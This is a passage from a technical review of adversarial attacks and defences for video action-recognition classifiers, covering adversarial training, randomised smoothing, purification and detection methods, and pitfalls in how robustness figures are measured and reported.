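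Lo and Patel studied this failure to generalise on the same architecture and dataset. They trained networks on either whole-clip PGD or patches, then tested them on both attacks and on two unseen ones: borders, and altered pixels scattered over each frame. Training on PGD gave some protection against scattered pixels but almost none against patches or borders. Training on patches gave the reverse. Training on the sum of the losses from both attacks gave more even protection, but clean accuracy fell to 68.9%.

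They trace part of the trouble to batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales each internal feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. During training, the layer computes both from the current batch and stores running averages of them for later use. If a feature averages 0 on clean clips and 4 on attacked ones, a single stored average of 2 would suit neither group.

Their defence, MultiBN, stores separate normalisation values for clean videos, PGD and patches, and shares all the other weights. At test time nobody tells the network what kind of video it has received, so a smaller 3D network estimates the type and produces a weight $\rho_k$ for each of the three branches. The layer's output is then a mixture:

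$$\hat{z} = \rho_1 z_1 + \rho_2 z_2 + \rho_3 z_3$$

where $z_k$ is the feature as branch $k$ normalises it. A hard choice of one branch would block the gradient, so Lo and Patel used Gumbel-Softmax, a function that comes close to a hard choice but remains differentiable. That let them train both networks together. An unfamiliar attack should go mostly to the branch for the attack it resembles.

The last column gives the share of videos that a network classifies correctly in all five conditions, including the clean one:

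| Training | Clean | PGD | Patch | Border | Scattered pixels | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| PGD only | 78.6% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 67.1% | 0.3% |
| Patches only | 82.6% | 12.5% | 69.0% | 54.0% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| Clean, PGD and patches, losses added | 68.9% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 18.5% | 49.6% | 17.3% |
| MultiBN, branch chosen by hand | 83.7% | 46.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 40.7% |
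| MultiBN | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 34.8% |

MultiBN correctly classifies twice as many videos under all five conditions as training with the added losses does, and it is also more accurate on clean videos. On HMDB51 it also beat the alternatives, but it classified only 5.0% of videos correctly under all five conditions.

Kinfu and Vidal object that Lo and Patel used weak attacks. Lo and Patel's PGD figures come from a budget of 4/255 and only five steps, so the 44.6% should be compared with Kinfu and Vidal's results at ε = 4, where the rising budget gave 42.2%, not with their 29.2% at ε = 8. MultiBN stayed ahead of the undefended network and the added-loss version when Lo and Patel varied the number of steps and the size of the changes. This answers the objection for the ranking, but the headline percentages were still measured under a mild attack.

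The module that weights the branches is another possible weak point. Lo and Patel tried an attack that raises the classification loss and the module's loss at once, and found that it worked less well than the ordinary attack. But this attack pushes the module towards any wrong answer, and their measurements of individual branches show that some wrong answers are much more useful to an attacker than others. When they computed the attack on a branch and classified the result with that same branch, accuracy under PGD was 46.4% with the PGD branch and 21.3% with the clean one. Under the border attack, it was 57.0% with the patch branch and 1.9% with the PGD branch. An attacker might therefore do better by steering a video towards one chosen branch and fooling that branch, though it isn't clear that one change to the video could do both within the budget.

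### Transformers and cheaper training

The networks in these experiments were convolutional. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also trained a Video Swin Transformer. They mainly wanted to cut training time, so their method attacks each training clip with a single gradient step.

One-step training carries a known risk, catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to defeat the one-step attack and stays helpless against attacks with more steps. To counter it, Wang and colleagues alter the clips before attacking them. A Gaussian filter splits each frame into broad shapes and fine detail. The method then shifts the detail by several frames and adds it back:

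$$X' = \mathrm{Shift}(X_{\text{detail}}, N) + X_{\text{broad}}$$

The network is less likely to rely on detail that no longer matches its frame, and Wang and colleagues argue that adversarial changes sit mostly in such detail. The best shift in their tests was $N = 6$. A stronger version also mixes the detail in space and time. An extra loss term penalises the network for giving different predictions on the mildly and strongly altered clips.

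They trained with a budget of 8/255 and tested with larger ones. One of the rival methods is OUDefend, from *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos*, which adds a block to the classifier to repair its internal features and trains the whole network together. The results for the transformer on UCF101 were:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 10/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | PGD, 10/255 | Minutes |
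| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 59.9% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 12.8% | not given |
| PGD with several steps | 40.2% | 27.1% | 22.1% | 43.7% | 372 |
| OUDefend | 39.1% | 23.7% | 20.8% | 43.1% | 518 |
| Kinfu and Vidal's adaptive training | 42.4% | 27.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% | 411 |
| Wang and colleagues' full method | 61.7% | 46.2% | 37.3% | 49.0% | 115 |

The large saving in time is plausible, but the accuracy figures call for more caution. The transformer trained on ordinary PGD scored 40.2% on clean videos and 43.7% under PGD. On HMDB51, a convolutional network trained the same way scored 15.7% on clean videos and 26.4% under attack. An attack should not raise accuracy, so evidently either the PGD test was flawed or its results are not comparable with the clean ones. The AutoAttack figures are more plausible because they are always below clean accuracy, but they come from the same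 experiments.

Much of the apparent gain also comes from higher clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack at 10/255, the transformer kept 67% of its correct answers with PGD training and 75% with the full method. If the full method had kept only 67%, it would still have scored about 41.6%. So roughly three quarters of its 19-point lead comes from classifying more clean videos correctly, which benefits users but doesn't make correct answers harder to overturn.

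All these classifiers were weak to begin with. With ordinary training, the transformer reached 59.9% accuracy on UCF101, compared with 92.3% for Kinfu and Vidal's pre-trained network. A method that improves clean accuracy here might not improve it for a stronger classifier.

The newest shared benchmark, by Plinskiy and colleagues, can't settle the matter because its ten defences all process the video before classification and none of its 30 models is adversarially trained. Its results without defences do suggest that the choice of network matters. Averaged over the attacks, robust accuracy ranged from 10.8% for R(2+1)D, a convolutional network, to 40.4% for TAdaFormer. These averages mix strong and weak attacks, though, and Plinskiy and colleagues found that attacks on TAdaFormer left larger visible distortions.

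### Certificates from random noise

Adversarial training always leaves open the possibility that a better attack exists. Randomised smoothing closes it for small enough changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and define a new one, $g$, by a vote over noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\bigl(f(x+\eta) = c\bigr), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

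The noise η is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σ on every pixel value. If the winning label has a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, no change with an L2 length below the following radius can alter the vote:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It gives 0 for $p = 0.5$ and about 1.28 for $p = 0.9$.

The proof asks how badly $f$ could behave, given only that it returns the winning label with probability $p$ around $x$. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change δ. Moving the centre of the noise by δ then lowers the winning label's probability to

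$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half exactly when the length of δ is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The argument doesn't depend on how $f$ works inside, so it applies to a 3D network or a transformer as well as to an image classifier.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and $p = 0.9$ give a radius of 0.64. On a 16-frame clip at 112 × 112, this covers a change of only about 0.2/255 per value if the attacker alters all the values equally, and only about 0.8/255 if the attacker puts the whole change into one frame. Guaranteeing the usual 8/255 across the clip requires a radius of 24.3. With $p = 0.9$, σ would have to be 19, so the noise would be 19 times as large as the full range from black to white.

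The same problem is milder for images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of predictions as correct at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3, but a perturbation that changes each value in a 224 × 224 image by up to 8/255 can have a length of 12.2.

### Applying smoothing to video

Video may do better than this arithmetic suggests. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise before losing the content that identifies the object. Neighbouring frames of a video are also nearly alike, so a network could in principle average them to cancel much of the noise. Averaging 16 frames of a still scene would cut the noise's standard deviation to a quarter.

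In *Smooth-Reduce*, Joshi, Pham and colleagues (2022) applied smoothing to a 3D ResNeXt-101 with about 86% clean accuracy on UCF101, using noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Accuracy often collapsed when they added noise, even though they had also trained the network on noisy clips. They suspect that 3D networks are hard to make robust to noise, but left investigating the cause to later work.

Joshi and colleagues try to make the vote more decisive. Their method takes overlapping stretches of 64 or 128 frames from a video, adds noise to each, and combines the classifier's scores for the stretches, using either the average or the maximum, before counting a vote. Both versions did better than ordinary smoothing, averaging did clearly better than taking the maximum, and longer stretches helped. The researchers still describe the certified radii for video as "somewhat low".

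Memory was another limit. Since nobody can compute $p$ exactly, the method estimates a lower bound for it from random samples, and gives no answer if the bound isn't above one half. Joshi and colleagues used 100,000 samples per input for images but only 1,000 for video. With 1,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001%, the bound can't exceed 0.9886 even if every vote agrees, so the radius can't exceed about 2.3σ, however robust the classifier is. At their highest noise level, that radius allows a change of at most 0.75/255 to every value of a 16-frame clip, and less for a longer video.

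The certified radii for overlapping stretches may also be too large. Joshi and colleagues add independent noise to each stretch, so the radius from Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to the total change across all the stretches. A frame that appears in four stretches carries the attacker's change into all four, which can double the change's total size. The radius that holds for the original video would then be half the calculated radius. Adding noise to the video once and cutting the stretches from the noisy copy would avoid the problem, but might lose some of the benefit of combining the stretches.

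## Cleaning or screening videos before they are classified

Defences that clean or screen videos leave the classifier's weights unchanged, whereas adversarial training requires retraining it. Someone who bought a classifier, or who lacks the data and hardware to retrain one, can therefore add either kind of defence. A cleaning defence, also called purification, alters each video before classification to remove any adversarial change. A screening defence rejects videos that show signs of an attack.

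Test results for these defences depend heavily on what the attacker knows. An attacker who doesn't know about the defence targets the classifier alone, as in Kinfu and Vidal's test of their generator, while one who knows about it can account for it when computing the attack. Researchers also usually test only on videos that the classifier gets right without the defence, so their figures are higher than they would be on the whole test set.

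### Shuffling the frames

Hwang and colleagues based their defence on their finding that classifiers depend little on motion. A network that can label a frozen video should also be able to label one whose frames are out of order. Reordering the frames might disrupt an adversarial attack, however, because the attacker computes each frame's change for a specific position in the clip.

They checked this by attacking a clip and then replacing all its frames with copies of one attacked frame. I3D's accuracy rose from 0.3% to 61.1%, compared with 69.1% for clean videos frozen in the same way. Every copy still contained the adversarial change, but the change apparently no longer worked in most positions.

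The defence moves short groups of frames. For I3D, it fills four positions at a time with four consecutive frames that start up to three frames earlier or later. For example, positions 13 to 16 might receive frames 10 to 13 or frames 15 to 18. It then combines the classifier's results over ten such shuffles. The best settings vary by network, and for X3D they move single frames by up to 16 positions. Hwang and colleagues chose the settings using accuracy under the same attack as in their reported results, which may slightly inflate those results.

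That attack was I-FGSM, which is PGD without a random start, with a budget of 4/255. They also tried expectation over transformation (EOT), an attack on randomised defences that averages the gradient over many random draws, here many shuffles:

| Network | Clean, shuffled | I-FGSM, no defence | I-FGSM, shuffled | EOT, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I3D | 97.7% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 97.6% |
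| SlowFast | 95.9% | 2.3% | 89.1% | 94.8% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 8.3% | 70.3% | 74.3% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 1.8% | 37.6% | 52.2% |

The I-FGSM attack targeted the classifier alone, while EOT targeted the classifier with the defence in place, yet EOT did less damage on all four networks. An attacker who knows about the shuffling can still use I-FGSM, so this version of EOT was not the strongest adaptive attack.

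Hwang and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible frame orders for EOT to cover, about 420,000 for I3D. But these orders all consist of shifts of at most three frames, so an adversarial change that still works after small shifts could work for most of them.

### Why the results for shuffling conflict

In 2026, Plinskiy and colleagues reported that shuffling gave almost no protection. Under I-FGSM at 8/255, robust accuracy was 5.3% with shuffling and 5.2% without any defence.

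The two tests used different networks. Plinskiy and colleagues pooled their results over many models, and the 19 listed in their table of results by model include none of the four that Hwang and colleagues tested, although the benchmark's software supports all four. Shuffling has little chance of working on some of the 19. TSN, for example, scores frames separately and averages the scores, so changing the order of the frames barely affects the output.

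The attacker's knowledge may also have differed. Plinskiy and colleagues say they used adaptive attacks wherever they could compute or approximate a gradient through the defence. Shuffling only copies frames, so it is easy to pass the gradient back to the source frames. However, their table doesn't mark which rows come from adaptive attacks.

Two later papers, both proposing rival defences, tested shuffling with and without this knowledge: Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VideoPure*, and Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FMVP*. The table gives accuracy with shuffling:

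| Test | Network and dataset | Budget | Attack on the bare classifier | Attack through the shuffling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hwang and colleagues | SlowFast, Kinetics-400 | 4/255 | 89.1% | 94.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | SlowFast, Kinetics-400 | 4/255 | 80.0% | 3.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Non-local, UCF101 | 4/255 | 84.1% | 5.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | C3D, UCF101 | 8/255 | 74.0% | 6.0% |

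The first two rows have the same kind of network, dataset and budget, and both adaptive attacks average over random shuffles, but the results are 94.8% and 3.0%. Jiang and colleagues probably did not copy the defence incorrectly, because their version still reached 80.0% against an attack that ignored it. A weak EOT attack in the original test is a more likely explanation. An attacker's knowledge of the defence is therefore enough to produce a gap as large as the one between 94.1% and 5.3%.

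The attacker may not need to know anything about the shuffling. Jiang and colleagues also tried the temporal-translation attack, which uses time-shifted copies of the clip and no information about the shuffling. It reduced accuracy to 5.0% for SlowFast on Kinetics-400 and to 12.9% for Non-local on UCF101.

The strength of the attack may also have contributed. Plinskiy and colleagues allowed changes twice as large. Hwang and colleagues divided their budget by 30 steps, giving 0.13 levels per step, whereas Kinfu and Vidal's rule gives about 1 level per step for the same budget.

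The attacker's goal probably doesn't explain the gap. Plinskiy and colleagues describe their attacks as targeted, while Hwang and colleagues' attack was untargeted. A targeted attack should be easier to disrupt because it has to produce one specific label after the shuffle.

It is unclear which of these differences produced the 5.3%. Plinskiy and colleagues don't report the group length, the largest shift or the number of shuffles combined, or a separate result for an attack on the undefended classifier. Their shuffling settings may not have suited most of their models. Running both kinds of attack on I3D and SlowFast, with the original settings, would largely answer the question.

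### VideoPure: adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model generates pictures or video by removing noise in many small steps. Because the model learns from clean data, it can also help remove an adversarial change from an attacked clip. A purifier adds enough noise to mask the change, then uses the model to remove both. More noise destroys more of the adversarial change but also more of the video.

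VideoPure uses an existing text-to-video diffusion model, so it needs no training. It works on a compressed version of the clip, $z_0$, with one eighth of the original height and width:

1. It adds noise over six steps. Instead of drawing the noise at random, it uses noise that the model predicts, which preserves more of the video. This alone works too well, since removing the noise also restores the adversarial change. VideoPure therefore applies the first frame's predicted noise to every frame, so that the noise removal no longer exactly reverses the noise addition. On Non-local with UCF101, this raised accuracy under PGD from 36.6% to 94.1%.
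2. It removes the noise again. At step $t$ the noisy version is $z_t = a_t z_0 + b_t\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the noise and the two weights satisfy $a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$. Subtracting the model's prediction of the noise, $\hat\epsilon$, and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean clip:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - b_t\,\hat\epsilon}{a_t}$$

3. It adjusts each estimate, pushing it away from the attacked input and towards agreement between neighbouring frames, which it aligns using optical flow.
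4. It decodes seven estimates, classifies each one, and takes the most common label.

Jiang and colleagues tested about 100 videos from each dataset at 4/255. Most of their attacks through the defence use BPDA, a shortcut in which the attacker runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier had left the video unchanged. DiffAttack instead computes the gradient through the purifier, in segments to save memory.

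| Attack | Non-local, UCF101 | SlowFast, UCF101 | Non-local, Kinetics-400 | SlowFast, Kinetics-400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96% | 98% | 91% | 93% |
| PGD on the bare classifier | 94.1% | 75.2% | 90% | 82% |
| Temporal translation on the bare classifier | 55.4% | 68.3% | 61% | 66% |
| PGD with BPDA | 100% | 90.1% | 98% | 91% |
| Temporal translation with BPDA | 80.2% | 85.1% | 73% | 82% |
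| PGD with DiffAttack | 89.1% | 63.4% | 81% | 71% |

The 100% figure can't be the accuracy under the strongest attack, because accuracy without an attack was only 96%. The figure also stayed at 100% when Jiang and colleagues raised the attack budget to 16/255, which suggests that BPDA gave the attacker a useless gradient.

Their tests of individual components support the same conclusion. Pushing the estimates away from the input raised accuracy under PGD with BPDA from 69.3% to 100%, but lowered it from 95.1% to 94.1% under PGD on the bare classifier. So this step mainly made the gradient harder to approximate, which was one of its stated purposes, rather than cleaning the videos better.

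The lowest figures in each column, which range from 55% to 66%, are a better guide. Even these are upper limits, because an attacker could choose the most effective attack for each video. Accuracy was 73.3% in a test with AutoAttack, also using BPDA, but the test covered only 30 videos because one component of the attack took 10.3 hours for a single video.

VideoPure took 8.5 seconds to purify each video on an RTX 3090 graphics card. DiffPure, an earlier image purifier that adds random noise, took 37.8 seconds in the same comparison. Plinskiy and colleagues include VideoPure in their software but not in their table of defence results.

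### FMVP: covering parts of the clip and rebuilding them

FMVP replaces a random part of the clip with noise and trains a network to reconstruct the original. The noise is meant to prevent what Tang and colleagues call lazy learning, in which a network trained to turn attacked clips into clean ones leaves them unchanged and still has a low error, because the two are so similar.

With $m$ as a mask of ones and zeros and $\eta$ as random noise, the starting point is

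$$x_0 = m \odot x_{\text{adv}} + (1-m)\odot \eta$$

In this method, called flow matching, the network learns the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which leads straight from this mixture to the clean clip $x_1$. At test time, FMVP follows the predicted velocity in ten steps. For example, a masked value of 0.9 whose clean value is 0.4 has a velocity of −0.5, so each step changes it by −0.05. Training also penalises errors in broad shapes more than errors in fine detail, where adversarial changes tend to show up.

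Tang and colleagues trained one version on PGD examples, one on examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which looks for a very small change, and one on noise alone. The table gives the averages over UCF101 and HMDB51 with C3D:

| Training | PGD | CW | DiffHammer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD examples | 87.5% | 81.0% | 22.0% |
| CW examples | 78.5% | 89.5% | 17.5% |
| Noise alone | 83.5% | 85.5% | 32.0% |

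Accuracy on clean videos was between 92% and 97%. Only DiffHammer, an attack designed for purifiers of this kind, computed its gradient through the defence. The best accuracy under DiffHammer was 32.0%, well above DiffPure's 8.5% but far below the 87.5% and 89.5% under attacks that targeted only the classifier. DiffHammer's gradient came from a four-step version of the purifier, while the test used ten steps, so a more exact gradient might lower the 32.0% further.

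Tang and colleagues compute robust accuracy only over videos that the attack caused the classifier to misclassify. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 80 of 100 videos, and purification corrects 70 of them. They would report 87.5%, but the accuracy over all 100 videos also depends on the other 20. It is 90% if those 20 are still classified correctly after purification, and 75% if purification causes the classifier to get 15 of them wrong.

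Taken literally, this definition can also leave out failures caused by an attack through the defence, because such an attack may produce a video that the defended system gets wrong but the bare classifier still gets right.

FMVP took 1.44 seconds per video on an RTX 4090. This can't be compared directly with VideoPure's 8.5 seconds because FMVP's clips contain an eighth as many values and it ran on a newer graphics card. FMVP also needs training, although a version trained on attacks against C3D worked about equally well in front of two other classifiers.

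### Compressing each frame

*Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing* (Song, Cong and colleagues, 2024) proposes SecVid, a much faster purifier. It uses compressive sensing, which reconstructs a signal from a small number of measurements by assuming that most of the signal's values are zero in a suitable representation.

SecVid uses a small convolutional network to turn each frame into groups of values. It then replaces each group with the nearest of 1,024 standard patterns, and a second network rebuilds the frame from these patterns. Training uses the classifier's original training videos but needs no access to the classifier.

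The replacement step can erase small changes. For example, if the two standard patterns are 0 and 10, a value that an attacker moves from 3.0 to 3.4 still becomes 0. But moving a value from 4.9 to 5.1 changes the result from 0 to 10. An attacker who knows the patterns could therefore look for values close to a boundary, where a tiny change has a large effect.

Song and colleagues tested SecVid on 3,911 adversarial videos from five black-box attacks on C3D and I3D. With SecVid applied first, the classifiers correctly labelled between 79% and 100% of the videos, depending on the attack, classifier and dataset. These figures are recovery rates, not accuracy over a whole test set, because all the videos had fooled the undefended classifier. SecVid lowered accuracy on clean videos by 2 to 5 percentage points. For C3D on UCF101, clean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 73.7%, and the time per video rose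 from 6.2 to 13.7 milliseconds.

None of these five attacks was optimised through the defence. Song and colleagues also report that SecVid withstands adversarial patches aimed at its sparse representation. They argue that it should stop white-box attacks just as well, but they assume the attacker knows the classifier and not SecVid. A stronger test would backpropagate the classification loss through both networks, using BPDA for the replacement step.

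### Checking whether neighbouring frames agree

Screening is easier than cleaning in that the defender doesn't have to recover the correct label. But someone must decide what to do with the rejected videos, and false alarms can make the system unusable.

The AdvIT detector checks the classifier's output against substitute frames built from optical flow. In Song and colleagues' version, each substitute comes from one of the three preceding frames with some noise added. Moving the pixels around should disrupt a carefully placed adversarial change but leave a clean video recognisable.

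AdvIT's results vary widely by attack. In Mumcu and Yilmaz's tests, its AUROC for telling attacked videos from clean ones was 0.84 to 0.97 against PGD, but only 0.25 to 0.54 against a colour flicker, which has no pattern within a frame that moving the pixels could disrupt. In Song and colleagues' tests, which included some attacks whose changes are smooth and consistent from frame to frame, AdvIT caught only 9% to 31% of attacked videos and took about 434 milliseconds per video.

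Thakur and Li, in *PAT*, avoid optical flow altogether. Their detector computes a "transition frame" from three neighbouring frames:

$$X_t^{\text{tr}} = \frac{X_{t-1}+X_{t+1}}{2} - X_t$$

A transition frame combines three video frames so that a still background cancels out. If a pixel has the value 100 in all three frames, the result is 0. If an attacker raises it to 106 in the middle frame, the result is −6, which is easier to detect with the background removed. A small network learns to distinguish clean transition frames from ones with random noise added, so it needs no adversarial examples for training. The detector rejects a video if at least three frames look adversarial.

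On UCF101, PAT detected 92.9% of videos in which the attack changed 9 of 40 frames (AUROC 0.976) and 88.3% of those in which it changed every frame (AUROC 0.941). Thakur and Li cite an AUROC of 0.97 for AdvIT against the 9-frame attack, so the difference between the two methods there is negligible.

These attacks targeted the classifier without taking PAT into account, and the formula suggests an easy way around PAT. If the attacker adds the same pattern $p$ to every frame, the average and the middle frame both rise by $p$, and the increases cancel. Unless the pattern pushes some pixels past black or white, the transition frame is exactly the same as for the clean video. Hwang and colleagues' test with one repeated pattern showed that such an attack can still be effective. Thakur and Li tested different networks, but no detector that uses only transition frames could catch this attack.

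FMVP can also detect attacked videos, because it predicts larger corrections for them. Its AUROC was 0.98 against PGD but 0.79 against CW, which makes much smaller changes.

### Comparing the label with a second model

Mumcu and Yilmaz check the classifier's answer against a model of a different kind. Their detector, VLAD, uses CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP compares 32 frames with the name of every action, and the detector turns the average scores into probabilities $p_c$. It then measures how far these are from the classifier's probabilities $p_a$:

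$$\alpha = \tfrac12\left[D_{KL}(p_a\,\|\,p_c) + D_{KL}(p_c\,\|\,p_a)\right]$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The detector rejects a video if α exceeds a threshold set on clean videos.

A version that sets the probability of the classifier's chosen label to 1 and all others to 0 worked better. The first divergence is then $-\ln p_c(k)$, where $k$ is the chosen label. If the classifier's label is "riding a bike" and CLIP gives that label a probability of 0.6, the divergence is 0.5. If an attack has changed the label to one that CLIP gives a probability of 0.001, the divergence is 6.9. Setting the chosen label to 1 helps against attacks such as the flicker, which leave the classifier with low confidence in its wrong label.

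Over four attacks on each of four classifiers, this version had a mean AUROC of 0.911 and a minimum of 0.837. AdvIT had a mean of 0.552, and the best earlier method, temporal shuffling, had 0.645. Mumcu and Yilmaz had turned shuffling into a detector by measuring how much it changes the classifier's output. On SlowFast under PGD, shuffling scored only 0.211, so it tended to change the output less for attacked videos than for clean ones. This is further evidence that some adversarial changes survive shuffling even when the attacker hasn't planned for it.

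VLAD is also fast, processing 78 to 290 frames per second depending on the graphics card. Its false alarms could be more common in practice than in the test, which included only videos that the classifier labelled correctly when clean. If the classifier mislabels a clean video, CLIP will often disagree with it, and VLAD may report an attack.

Mumcu and Yilmaz assumed an attacker with full access to the classifier, but they didn't test one who also targets the detector. They concede that an attack that also fools CLIP could succeed. CLIP's weights are public, so an attacker could run PGD on both models at once, pushing them towards the same wrong label. As their predictions converged, α would fall and the misclassified video would pass the check.

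## Checking a robustness figure reported for a video classifier

A video classifier may score 40% robust accuracy because it resists attacks, or because the attack was weak or missed most of the frames. To tell which, a reader needs to know what the attacker could change and how the testers sampled the videos and combined the results.

### Which frames the attack reaches

Classifiers sample a video in very different ways. *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, by Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, lists settings in which I3D takes 8 frames spaced 8 apart, or about two seconds of video at 30 frames per second. TimeSformer, a transformer, also takes 8 frames but spaces them 32 apart, which covers more than eight seconds. An attacker who alters 64 consecutive frames could change all of I3D's input frames but only two of TimeSformer's. TimeSformer would probably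 look more robust just because the attack missed most of its input.

The number of frames also matters, because with the same limit per value, the largest allowed change to a 32-frame clip has twice the L2 norm of that for an 8-frame clip.

Averaging over clips can hide a successful attack. Suppose the correct action scores 4 points more than a wrong one in each of ten clips, and an attack on one clip puts the correct action 10 points behind in that clip. The average lead is then (9 × 4 − 10)/10, or 2.6, so the label stays correct. A tester who attacks one clip and then averages all ten would report high robust accuracy, although the classifier failed on the only clip attacked. If the attacker is assumed to know how the system samples videos, the attack should cover every clip the system averages and follow the gradient of the average score.

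### How testers count the budget and the videos

A limit of 8/255 applies to the largest change, but some papers report an average. Ramesh Babu and colleagues use the mean absolute perturbation, which was 0.735 for their blur attack on TSM with UCF101 and 6.023 for V-BAD. An average over a whole clip can hide large local changes. An attack that alters 1% of the values by 100 levels has a mean of only 1 but exceeds 8/255, while one that alters every value by 8 levels has a mean of 8 and stays within the limit.

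Ramesh Babu and colleagues also used only videos that the classifier had labelled correctly, so their success rates need converting before anyone compares them with robust accuracy over all videos. If every lost correct label counts as a successful attack, the conversion is

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

### Whether the change survives compression

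PGD usually perturbs frames in memory, where a pixel value can change by a fraction of a level. Saving the video rounds the values, and compression discards some fine detail. Both steps can alter the perturbation, which matters in Armory's UCF101 scenario because the attacker is the video's author and prepares the file before distributing it.

Compression restored accuracy to 81% there, but only against changes of about 1 level. Accuracy was 47% at 2 levels and 23% at 4. Compression had almost no effect on patches covering a tenth of the frame (2% without compression, 1% with it) or on a flicker of medium visibility (39% without, 40% with).

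A success rate measured in memory, before the video is compressed, can therefore exaggerate the danger from very small changes. But an attacker who expects compression can include an approximation of it in the attack, so these recovery figures may be too optimistic. Testers should also compress the clean videos to separate the attack's effect from compression's.

### VCR-Bench as a worked case

VCR-Bench, a benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, supports 30 models, 14 attacks and 10 defences. In its main tests on 100 Kinetics-400 videos, white-box attacks have a perturbation budget of 8/255 and run for up to 20 steps, while iterative black-box attacks run for up to 200.

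The software samples each video in a fixed way, applies any defence, and then resizes and crops the frames as the model requires. The final test includes the defence even if the attack was generated without it.

Plinskiy and colleagues report results for 19 models, averaged over attacks. A selection shows the range:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy | Average steps |
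| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAdaFormer | 80.0% | 49.5% | 40.4% | 18.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.1% | 66.0% | 28.6% | 12.7 |
| TSM | 63.1% | 54.9% | 28.5% | 14.7 |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 27.0% | 12.5 |
| TimeSformer | 75.2% | 66.1% | 25.5% | 13.3 |
| TSM with non-local layers | 62.6% | 64.2% | 22.4% | 14.4 |
| R(2+1)D | 47.0% | 76.9% | 10.8% | 15.7 |

High clean accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. UniFormerV2 had the highest clean accuracy of all 19 models but lost more than two thirds of its correct answers.

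Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that how a model combines information across frames matters more than whether it is a convolutional network or a transformer. The closest comparison to a controlled one is between TSM with and without non-local layers, which let distant parts of a clip influence each other. The version with these layers lost more of its correct answers. Most of the other models differ in too many ways for the table to show what made them more or less robust.

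TAdaFormer's lead might partly reflect attacks that stopped too soon. Attacks on it averaged 18.9 of the 20 allowed steps, compared with 11 to 16 for most models, so many may have run out of steps before succeeding. The high step count isn't conclusive, because attacks on another model, ActionCLIP, averaged 20 steps and still succeeded 72% of the time. Running the attacks on TAdaFormer for 100 or 200 steps would be an easy way to check.

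The attacks were also targeted, so the robust accuracies in the table might be lower under untargeted attacks, which are easier to carry out.

### Scoring the worst attack on each video

The averages in the model table combine attacks of very different strength. Without a defence, robust accuracy across the models was 5.2% under I-FGSM but 67.0% under ST-Adv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The benchmark's defence results cover seven attacks:

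| Defence | I-FGSM | ST-Adv | Average of seven attacks | Lowest of the seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.2% | 67.0% | 23.7% | 3.8% |
| Crop and resize | 9.2% | 71.4% | 35.1% | 6.8% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 63.5% | 36.2% | 8.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 61.8% | 26.6% | 4.4% |
| Shuffling | 5.3% | 67.2% | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Temporal median | 3.8% | 61.8% | 21.1% | 2.9% |

(The result for shuffling conflicts with the much higher figures that its inventors reported.)

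The average without a defence is 23.7%, but leaving out ST-Adv and one other weak attack lowers it to 6.8%. Rotation raises the average by 12.5 percentage points but the lowest result by only 4.2. The 4.2-point gain is more relevant because an attacker would pick an attack that works.

TAdaFormer's 40.4% probably isn't due to the weak attacks alone. Assuming the figure weights the same seven attacks equally, accuracy under the five stronger attacks would average about 25% even if the two weak ones did no damage and left it at 80%. That is well above the 6.8% across models, but one of the five could still reduce TAdaFormer's accuracy almost to zero.

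The runs behind these averages also seem to differ. On one fixed set of 100 videos, clean accuracy would be a whole percentage, but the unrounded figure for TAdaFormer is 79.96%. Clean accuracy calculated from the undefended robust accuracy and success rate is about 74% for most of the seven attacks, but about 54% for the attack with the lowest robust accuracy (3.8%), so that attack probably ran on a different mix of models or videos.

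Taking the lowest result for any single attack is better than averaging, but it can still be far too high. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends choosing the most effective attack separately for each input:

$$\text{worst-case robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a c_{i,a}$$

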